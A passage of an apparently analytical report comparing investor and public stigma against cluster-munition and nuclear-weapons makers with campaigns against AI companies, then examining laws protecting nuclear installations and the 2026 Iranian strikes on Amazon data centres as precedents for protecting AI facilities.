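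In 2018 the charity Humanity & Inclusion reported that the number of financial institutions backing cluster munition producers had halved from 166. Part of that fall probably came from companies leaving the business, since their shareholders then dropped off the list. ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaigners' yearly survey, names several that left. Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped making the weapons in 2015, calling itself "a responsible military technology manufacturer", and Textron, the last American maker, stopped in 2016. Neither company's government had joined the convention, so the stigma had spread beyond the countries the treaty binds.

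Textron faced pressure from more than investors. The US government last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007, which left the company dependent on foreign orders, and Textron blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting export approval. The Israeli company Elbit Systems is a better example of financial pressure. In late 2018 it bought Israel Military Industries, the country's last maker of cluster munitions, and HSBC sold its Elbit shares at about the same time. Within weeks Elbit denied making cluster bombs, and in 2020 it confirmed that it had discontinued them.

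Production of cluster munitions continued. In early 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) described a reported Pentagon deal, worth at least $210 million, to buy cluster shells from a company owned by the Israeli government. Humanity & Inclusion's *HI Joins 36 Organizations to Urge the US to Stop the Purchase* (2026) names the company as Tomer. Because the state owns Tomer, pension funds have no shares in it to sell. Exclusion by investors worked on companies that needed private money and had other products to sell, but it gave investors no leverage over a government that wanted the weapon.

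### Nuclear weapons makers

PAX, a Dutch peace group, and ICAN, the campaign behind the treaty banning nuclear weapons, publish the "Don't Bank on the Bomb" reports, which name the companies that build nuclear weapons and the institutions that finance them. The latest, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), found 301 institutions with significant ties to 25 companies between January 2023 and September 2025, up from 260 in the previous report.

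| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds held | 461 | 477 | 514 | 709 |
| Loans and underwriting | 286 | 276 | 270 | 300 |

These sums overstate the money that goes into nuclear weapons, because they include an investor's whole stake in companies such as Boeing and Honeywell, which also make many other products. Higher share prices probably explain much of the jump in 2025. Vanguard and BlackRock alone held $203 billion, much of it in index funds, which buy every company in a market automatically.

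The earlier figures are more awkward for the campaigners. Muñoz reported in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of institutions with significant exposure had fallen by a quarter since the ban treaty came into force in 2021. But the total value of the shares and bonds rose between 2022 and 2024 because other institutions' holdings grew.

The number of institutions restricting investment in nuclear weapons makers grew for a time. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* puts it at 35 in 2014 and over 100 after the treaty took effect. The latest full count, in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Moving Away from Mass Destruction* (2023), was 109. Of these, 55 excluded nuclear weapons makers completely. The others had gaps in their policies, such as covering actively managed funds but not index funds.

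Since then, war in Europe has made arms respectable again. Muñoz and Snyder report that the Danish pension fund PFA and the Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar loosened their previously complete exclusions, and that Allianz decided to allow nuclear weapons makers in its funds for ethically minded investors. Bloomberg Law's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026) describes a survey of fund managers in which 34% were willing to invest in nuclear weaponry and 38% forbade stakes in its makers. In December 2025 the European Commission limited the weapons that count as unacceptable in sustainable finance to those that treaties widely prohibit: anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. It said explicitly that nuclear weapons were not on the list.

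Norway may be the next to change. Its $2.1 trillion oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, has long refused to invest in nuclear weapons makers. In October 2026 a government commission proposed an exception for producers in allied nuclear-armed states. ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* reports that the commission's chairman, Svein Gjedrem, defended making such weapons as ethical if it complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exception would extend that treaty's inequality to finance, since the fund could invest in makers of American warheads but not of Indian ones. The proposal has met strong opposition, including within the governing Labour Party, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). A Greens politician called it "completely crazy". Parliament is due to vote in June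 2027.

### Money or reputation

Finance research gives little support to the claim, often made by campaigners, that divestment deprives a company of capital. When one investor sells a share, another buys it, and the buyer needs only a slightly higher expected return. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical divestment at its current scale raises a company's cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To raise it by a full percentage point, ethical investors would have to own more than 80% of all investable wealth.

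The best evidence of a larger effect comes from alcohol, tobacco and gambling. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer of these shares, and that the shares earned about a quarter of a percentage point more per month than comparable ones. Shunning by investors should produce this pattern, because it keeps a share's price low relative to the company's profits. But David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi showed in 2017 that ordinary features of these companies, such as high profitability, could account for the extra return. A 1999 study by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on the share prices of companies with business there, although that campaign was far larger than the one against nuclear weapons makers.

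Stigma more plausibly hurts companies by damaging their reputation. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University reviewed divestment campaigns in 2013 and concluded that the direct financial effect was small but that stigma could frighten off suppliers, recruits and customers. Restrictive laws followed almost every campaign they reviewed, from tobacco to South Africa. Public anger may have caused both the divestment and the laws, so this does not prove that divestment led to the laws.

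Selling shares may also achieve less than keeping them and voting. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in *Exit versus Voice* (2022) that this is true if most shareholders care even slightly about the harm a company does.

### Why AI companies are harder to shun

Arms makers sell to a few governments, which keep buying missiles regardless of what pension funds think. AI companies seem more exposed to public disapproval because they sell to more than a billion people, any of whom could leave. But many people now use AI every day at work, so avoiding an AI company would be harder for them than avoiding a missile maker, which requires them to give up nothing.

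Investors can also exclude nuclear weapons makers more easily than big technology companies. Norway's oil fund excluded Boeing, Airbus, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin for years at a bearable cost. In August 2025 it sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories. Its ethics council was then planning to review Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell computing services to the Israeli government, but in November the Norwegian parliament suspended the council's work. According to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025), the seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares, and the fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's annual budget. Arild Hermstad, the Greens' leader, concluded that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

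Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, may have exaggerated the danger of having to sell the technology holdings. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the ethics council in protest, said the holdings had never been at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). If she is right, the suspension is even stronger evidence of the companies' power, because the mere possibility of a sale was enough to stop the council's work.

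The dispute was over Israel, and nobody had proposed excluding these companies for trying to build superintelligence. Excluding them for that would be harder still. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, so an investor who wanted no part in the race would have to avoid much of the American stock market. Someone with an ordinary pension probably already has money invested in these companies.

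### Boycotts and shareholder votes

The clearest AI boycott so far followed a dispute over military use. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Fudan University, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. A campaign called QuitGPT, which was already urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, gained support, and within days Anthropic's Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

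Customers evidently will leave an AI company for a rival over a visible moral difference. But even a few million departing users would have been less than 1% of the roughly 900 million people who then used ChatGPT every week, although paying subscribers matter more to OpenAI than that percentage suggests. Many of those who left went to another company in the same race. A boycott of one laboratory can discourage a particular contract, but it does little against bids for superintelligence if customers switch to a competitor that is also pursuing it.

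Shareholder resolutions have had less effect. In 2024, proposals that Apple and Netflix report on their use of AI won about 37% and 43% of the vote, which is high for proposals that management opposes. Neither proposal asked the company to limit its AI work, and neither company was a leading contender to build superintelligence. At Meta and Alphabet, which are contenders, the founders hold special shares that give them a majority of votes. Outside shareholders put several AI proposals to both companies in 2025, and all failed.

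### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement condemning the company. Four of Anthropic's co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the centre's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

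*The MisAnthropic Statement* objects that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". Its signers accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports more specific charges from the centre's announcement, which says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

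The signers include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Oliver Hart, who co-wrote *Exit versus Voice*. Max Tegmark and Andrea Miotti, who want to ban superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signers run AI companies.

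Anthropic had defended its change of policy in February by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. More generally, it holds that powerful AI is coming anyway and that safety-minded companies should be at the front. Both arguments depend on what rivals would do, and neither is a denial that the company is racing. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 it asked for changes that weakened a California safety bill, SB 1047, and then gave the bill cautious support. In 2025 it endorsed the state's milder SB 53.

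The share sale went ahead as planned. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and the shares closed their first day up 17%, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, *Fortune* reported.

The sale is weak evidence of whether the statement damaged Anthropic's reputation. The largest buyers had probably placed their orders before it appeared, and research on divestment suggests that a share price would hardly move even if many ethical investors stayed away. Recruitment, the terms that governments demand and the reception of Anthropic's next policy proposal would be better evidence, but any effect on them would take months to appear. The sale shows that investors with tens of billions of dollars to spend did not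 regard an attempt to build self-improving AI as disqualifying, even though the company itself calls it dangerous. Nuclear weapons makers raise money just as easily, but some large funds still refuse on principle to hold their shares.

The breadth of the coalition also limits what it can stigmatise. Verdon and Miotti can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical, but not that building superintelligence is wrong. The statement therefore stigmatises a company and its claim to be safe much more than it stigmatises bids for superintelligence, which the norm would forbid.

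### Does it make sense to single out the cautious company?

If the public punishes Anthropic for weakening its safety policy but ignores companies that never had a serious one, executives have a reason to promise less. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, while Anthropic had the highest overall grade in both 2025 editions. Anthropic was penalized in November for too little restraint, after losing government business in February for keeping two restrictions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that other companies were already weakening their safety commitments.

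The critics reply that a reputation for caution is valuable because it attracts customers, as it did during the boycott of ChatGPT, and researchers who would refuse to work elsewhere. If a company can keep that reputation while dropping the difficult promises behind it, its rivals learn that they need only the reputation. On this view, criticism protects the incentive to be careful. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that founding a "safety-first" competitor sped up the race so much that nothing the company did later could make up for it. The post is, by its own account, not a balanced analysis, and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

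The critics are right that a reputation for safety needs scrutiny. Their argument justifies criticising Anthropic for its broken promises, but it does not explain why companies that promised nothing should escape criticism. Campaigners who think building superintelligence is wrong however carefully it is done would have to condemn every company that attempts it, just as "Don't Bank on the Bomb" lists all 25 weapons makers, whether or not they advertise their ethics.

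A campaign to stigmatize AI laboratories would also need to tell them how to end the stigma. Textron and Elbit could escape the stigma of cluster munitions by ending one product line and announcing it. The signers of the November statement ask the public to reject Anthropic but do not say what the company would have to do for them to withdraw the charge.

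## Attacks on nuclear plants and on AI data centres

Investors, customers and staff can only withhold money or labour from an AI company, but an enemy government can destroy its buildings. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The rules on attacking nuclear installations are the nearest precedent for a norm against striking AI facilities. They cover less than most people suppose, and governments that broke them have seldom faced serious consequences.

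### The rules on nuclear installations

Armies may normally attack any military objective. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states, makes an exception for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. VCDNP's *Attacks on nuclear facilities* (2022) explains that armies may not attack these, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release "dangerous forces" (water or radiation) and cause severe losses among civilians. ICRC's *Works and installations containing dangerous forces*, a Red Cross guide, adds that armies may not attack them in reprisal either.

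A nuclear power station loses this protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations by supplying electricity, and if an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, the governments that negotiated the protocol could not agree on complete immunity for nuclear power plants. The article covers only power stations, not enrichment plants or research reactors. It probably does not cover a half-built power station with no fuel in it either, because such a station has no radiation to release.

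The exception for military support could matter more as AI companies buy nuclear power. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If a reactor supplied a data centre that ran an army's targeting software, an enemy could argue that the reactor had lost its special protection.

Several of the countries most likely to attack a nuclear site have not accepted Article 56. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan never ratified the protocol, and Britain and France ratified it with reservations that refuse absolute protection. Countries outside the protocol are still bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that apply to every state. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) gives the customary rule, which requires only that attackers take "particular care".

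India and Pakistan have a stronger rule between themselves. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its enrichment plant at Kahuta. In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, each country promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. It covers reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Unlike Article 56, it protects plants that make material for bombs and has no exception for military use.

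Every 1 January, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites, with coordinates. *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) dates the first exchange to 1992. The latest was the 35th in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026), and it took place even though the two countries had fought for four days the previous May.

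Nobody checks the lists, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first one. Both countries still seem to have kept the promise. During the fighting in May 2025, rumours spread that India had bombed a nuclear site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. The denial suggests that Indian officers thought they would have to justify such an attack. But India had good reasons to avoid those sites anyway, because it feared fallout and Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed.

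The IAEA's members have tried to write a broader rule. In a 1990 resolution, their General Conference declared that the Security Council would have to act immediately if an inspected nuclear installation, working or under construction, were attacked. In 2009 the conference agreed that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities, or threat of one, violates the principles of the UN Charter. These decisions do not bind governments. In September 2025 Iran proposed a new resolution against such attacks, then withdrew it. Diplomats said the United States had raised the possibility of cutting the agency's funding if the resolution passed.

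### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. No radiation escaped because the reactor was not yet running. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that Iraq had meant to use the reactor to make bombs and that Israel had acted in self-defence.

Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. It also held that Iraq was entitled to redress and asked Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors. Even the United States voted in favour, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister so that it contained no sanctions. Israel paid no compensation and kept inspectors out of its reactor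 at Dimona. The United States delayed deliveries of F-16 fighters to Israel for about two months.

The IAEA suspended technical aid to Israel. When its General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in 1982, the American delegation walked out, and the United States stayed out of the agency's work until the following year. The attempt to punish Israel therefore probably did more harm to the IAEA than to Israel.

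Disapproval faded as opinion of Iraq changed. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, sent a satellite photograph of the ruins and a note of thanks to the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the raid had pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme.

Other raids drew less criticism from the start. Iraqi aircraft repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the Security Council never passed a resolution about it. When Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, hardly any government objected. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, which made it awkward to condemn the raid as an attack on a nuclear site.

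### Zaporizhzhia

Article 56 binds both Russia and Ukraine. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe, on 4 March 2022, after a battle that set a training building on fire. Its six reactors stopped producing electricity that September, but the fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need power from outside the plant.

Fighting keeps cutting off outside power to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. IAEA's *Update 301* (2025) counted the loss of all outside power on 4 July 2025 as the ninth since the invasion. A year later the count had reached 21, according to News On AIR's *IAEA says Ukraine’s Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant loses off-site power for 21st time* (2026). The plant lost outside power more often in that year than in the first three years of the war, and each time it relied on diesel generators alone for cooling.

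The IAEA's board condemned Russia's actions in March 2022, with only Russia and China voting against. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 99 to 9, with 60 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russia complied with neither resolution. Any penalty it suffered is hard to separate from the sanctions for the invasion as a whole. Rosatom, the Russian state company that runs the captured plant, kept building reactors in Hungary, Turkey and Egypt.

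The IAEA has done more by keeping staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022, which makes it harder for either side to lie about the plant's condition. It is harder to establish who is responsible for an attack. When drones hit the dome over one reactor in April 2024, Russia blamed Ukraine, and Ukraine denied it. More recently, World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* reported that the agency had condemned the reported killing, in a drone strike, as an "unacceptable attack", but the agency's information about the death came from Russia. The denials show that neither government wants people to think it would endanger a reactor. But a government risks little by condemning an attack when it can plausibly blame its enemy.

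### Iran's nuclear sites and the Gulf

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, hitting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. All three were under IAEA safeguards. None was a power station, so Article 56 would not have protected them even if the attackers had ratified it.

Governments divided much as they do on other questions. Russia and China condemned the attacks, and the BRICS leaders jointly condemned them in July. The G7 had affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that nuclear facilities should never be attacked. The Security Council could not have passed another resolution like 487, because the United States, which has a veto, had joined the attacks.

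The strikes again did the most damage to inspections. According to The New Region's *Iran slams IAEA ‘silence, indifference’ regarding US attacks* (2026), Iranian officials blamed the IAEA for not condemning the strikes and claimed that its earlier resolution on Iran's breaches had served as a pretext. In September, after European governments restored UN sanctions, Iran announced that it would suspend cooperation with the agency.

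Israel openly defended its attacks on the enrichment plants but denied attacking Bushehr, by then Iran's only working nuclear power station, whose reactor was full of fuel. On 19 June an Israeli military spokesman said that Israel had struck Bushehr, but an official soon called the statement a mistake.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear power stations were soon at risk on both sides of the Gulf. On 17 May a drone started a fire in a generator just outside the inner perimeter of Barakah, the only nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates. One reactor relied on emergency diesel generators until outside power returned, but radiation levels stayed normal. World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants* reports that Grossi warned the UN Security Council of the "most serious" consequences of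 a direct hit.

On 19 July Iran's atomic energy organisation announced that American projectiles had struck Darkhovin, a nuclear power station under construction in the south-west, and called the strike a violation of international law, according to Xinhua's *Construction site in SW Iran's Darkhovin nuclear power plant attacked* (2026). The attribution to the United States rests on Iran's account. The IAEA said it was looking into the reports and expected no radiological risk. It added that when inspectors last visited, the site was in the very early stages of construction and contained no nuclear material. Grossi called for military restraint near all nuclear sites. Iran wanted him to condemn the United States by name, and its foreign ministry complained of the agency's "silence and indifference".

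Iran had a point, because the 1990 resolution covers plants under construction and the Security Council condemned the raid on Osirak, a reactor that was still unfinished. In practice, governments now react mainly to the danger of radiation. They have responded to attacks on enrichment plants and building sites with little more than statements, while attackers avoid hitting working reactors or deny having done so. So far nobody has breached the reactor of a nuclear power station, although the fighting at Zaporizhzhia has come close enough to suggest that this is due to luck as well as restraint.

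A data centre contains nothing comparable to a reactor core. If fear of radiation sustains the nuclear norm, campaigners for a norm against striking AI facilities will need to point to another harm that people fear as much.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

At the start of the 2026 war, Iranian Shahed drones directly hit two data centres in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis in Just Security, and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, both date the strikes to 1 March. Some later accounts give 2 March, the day Amazon confirmed them. UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of anyone deliberately targeting commercial data centres in a military operation.

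In a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *Iran’s revenge*, AWS told customers that the attacks had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage. People in the UAE could not use banking, payment and food-delivery apps. Unlike some past software faults at AWS, the attacks did not cause a worldwide outage.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards, the branch of Iran's armed forces that carried out the attack, wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iran also claimed that the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026) in *In the Line of Fire*. No public evidence supports the claim about American military use. The US military does buy cloud services from Amazon, but its contractors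 must normally store its data inside the United States or on its own bases.

On 5 March American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran in response. Iranian news agencies then published a list of dozens of sites in the region that they described as "enemy technology infrastructure" fit to attack, including data centres owned by large American companies. Both sides had thus bombed data centres within days of the first such strike, and neither had an interest in arguing that this was wrong.

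Threats and attacks continued into the spring. The Guards warned American technology companies that they were targets and told employees to leave their workplaces. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports another strike on Amazon in Bahrain a day later. Digi Bangla Tech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026) reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, but did not at first name the company. Days later, Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Of all the sites named in either side's grievances, this came closest to a facility built for the most advanced AI.

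A June ceasefire collapsed in July. On 21 July, two days after the reported strike on Darkhovin, the Guards claimed that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that they called the attack retaliation for Darkhovin. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain* quotes a different explanation, that the attack continued an operation against the region's radars and air defences.

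The IRGC's claim that cruise missiles destroyed AWS infrastructure in Bahrain remains unconfirmed. Iran's state news agency carried it, but Amazon did not comment. Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks, without saying what they targeted. The AWS status page showed no new damage, according to BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*, but this is weak evidence because Amazon's Bahrain operation had already been offline for months. The IAEA could comment only on Darkhovin, and it had not confirmed the attack there or who was responsible.

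Amazon gave its final assessment of the earlier damage on 15 September. It could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three zones in the UAE, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS builds at least three zones, or groups of data centres, in each region, far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. In Bahrain the damage spread over several zones and exceeded what the system was designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering putting data centres underground. Governments would have less reason to do this if they expected a norm to protect the buildings.

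### When a data centre is a lawful target

International law has no counterpart to Article 56 for data centres. The ordinary rules on targets apply, regardless of who started the war. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so these rules bind them as customary law.

An attacker must first decide whether the building is a military objective. To qualify, it must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A data centre that processes intelligence or runs targeting software would normally meet both conditions. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough, because the building itself must serve the army or be about to. According to Just Security, a centre that trained a military model in the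 past but has no further part in the war does not qualify.

This last point limits when the law would allow an attack on a laboratory. A data centre training a powerful model for a company's customers is a civilian object until it serves an army, or until an enemy has good reason to think it soon will.

When in doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian. An army therefore may not bomb a data centre to find out what is inside, which is roughly how Iranian television described the purpose of the March strikes. Retaliation for Darkhovin does not make a data centre a lawful target either. If the July strike happened, it hit a site that was already out of service, and it is hard to see what military advantage that offered.

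Most large data centres would serve both an army and civilians. On the prevailing view, military use turns the whole building into a military objective. The attacker must still apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that damage to civilian parts of a building that cannot be attacked separately does not count as civilian harm, so one military customer could remove a thousand civilian customers' servers from the calculation. The Red Cross says that such damage does count, so an attacker would have to weigh the loss of every server used only by civilians.

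Harm outside the building counts on both views, but only if it is foreseeable and, on the usual reading, physical. Losing access to a bank account for a week does not count unless it leads to something like hunger. Harm to patients would count if a hospital lost its records and could not treat them. But the attacker may not know that the hospital depends on the data centre, because cloud companies keep such information secret.

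If an army keeps copies of its data in several places, destroying one data centre gains the attacker little. Just Security concludes that the strike still offers some definite advantage, but a small one to weigh against civilian harm. UNIDIR argues that an attacker must assess the advantage without regard to backups, but it is discussing whether the building is a military objective at all, and Just Security also disregards backups at that step. The two positions would conflict if UNIDIR's rule also applied to proportionality, because attackers could then weigh the centre's full value against civilian harm even if its loss would barely affect the enemy.

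| Question | Just Security | Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, on the blog Opinio Juris | UNIDIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the March strikes lawful? | Nobody can say without knowing whether an army used the buildings | Probably war crimes, since nothing public shows military use | No verdict |
| What if an army shared the building? | It is a lawful target, subject to proportionality and precautions | A drone cannot single out the military servers, so the strike may still be indiscriminate | It may be a lawful target |
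| Must armies stay out of civilian data centres? | Where feasible | Yes, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area | An open question, as is the division of duties between states and companies |

Moffet and Travers rely partly on the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to how the law applies to cyber operations. By its reasoning, an attacker who disables a whole data centre to reach a few military servers acts indiscriminately if a more precise cyberattack could have reached them. This is persuasive when the attacker is a country with good hackers, but less so when it has only drones, since the manual objects to ignoring a more precise method that was available. Just Security's reluctance to judge fits the evidence better, though its own analysis partly supports Moffet and Travers, since it finds that the strikes broke the law if no army was using the buildings or about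 to.

Either way, whether the attack was a crime depends on facts that only Amazon and its military customers know. Outsiders could see immediately that Osirak had been bombed, and the Security Council condemned the attack within two weeks. When a data centre is attacked, people can see the fire but still argue for months about whether the attack was a crime.

### Copying the India-Pakistan agreement

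A list of protected AI sites would avoid much of this argument. Governments would agree in advance which buildings nobody may attack, and a breach would be obvious. The first objection is that an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

This objection is weaker than it looks for large data centres. They cover huge areas, use enormous amounts of electricity and are difficult to hide, as UNIDIR points out, and Iran's news agencies compiled their own list without help. India and Pakistan also knew about most of each other's nuclear sites before they exchanged coordinates. A list reveals something new only about secret sites, and governments can leave those off, as India and Pakistan reportedly did in 1992, but the agreement then does not protect those sites.

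A list with too much detail would be dangerous, because an enemy who wanted to hurt civilians would learn exactly which building to hit. However, attackers need only weigh the civilian harm they can foresee, so a government would gain legal protection by announcing that a certain data centre runs its hospitals and water supply. For this reason, Hickey and colleagues advise companies to tell potential enemies about such harm.

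Military use is the harder obstacle to a similar agreement on data centres. India and Pakistan agreed to spare each other's nuclear sites, even those that made material for bombs. They could do so because, once the bombs exist, destroying an enrichment plant gives little advantage in a short war. A data centre that finds targets for an army is useful to it every hour, so the enemy is unlikely to promise to leave it running. If the promise covered every data centre, armies would also have a reason to move their software into civilian ones for protection.

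Governments could instead list only sites that do no military work. Each side would then have to trust the other's list, because inspectors can't tell from the outside what a building is used for. Hickey and colleagues doubt that many technology companies can currently separate military from civilian work, because government customers often buy the same commercial products as everyone else. Some armies have managed to separate the two. Just Security notes that South Korea keeps its defence data in a dedicated centre, and that a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon also sells the Pentagon self-contained data centres that can be installed away from civilian ones.

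The Red Cross is developing something similar for computer networks. Its "digital emblem" would be a machine-readable mark, secured by cryptography, for the systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations. Developers announced a prototype in July 2026. Like the three orange circles that Article 56 prescribes for nuclear plants and dams, the mark identifies protected things but does not determine what deserves protection. Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that it may not solve the problem of shared use.

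The two cases also differ in who owned the sites. India and Pakistan each listed installations on their own soil that their governments controlled. The burned data centres belonged to Amazon, an American company, but stood in the UAE and Bahrain and served customers in many countries. An agreement between the United States and Iran to protect the data centres would have had to include the Gulf states, which would have had to keep American military work out of buildings they did not own. UNIDIR warns that the cloud also spreads military work into neutral countries, which gives an enemy a reason to attack far from the fighting.

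Finally, India and Pakistan both feared that radioactive fallout from a bombed reactor in Punjab could drift across the border, so each protected its own people by sparing the other's plants. Bombing a data centre releases no fallout, so mutual vulnerability would have to take the place of that fear. The United States and China both depend heavily on data centres that they cannot fully defend, and each could do the other great damage.

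A realistic agreement would probably be narrow. Two rivals could list a few dozen of their largest civilian data centres, promise to keep military work out of them, accept some form of inspection, and promise not to attack each other's sites. If they copied the wording of the agreement between India and Pakistan, which forbids "any action" aimed at damage, the promise would cover hacking and sabotage as well as bombing. The agreement would not protect data centres that armies use. Any government that wanted to keep the option of sabotaging a rival's attempt to build superintelligence would also reject it, because the sites where companies trained their most advanced models would be among the first listed.

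## The threat to sabotage superintelligence projects

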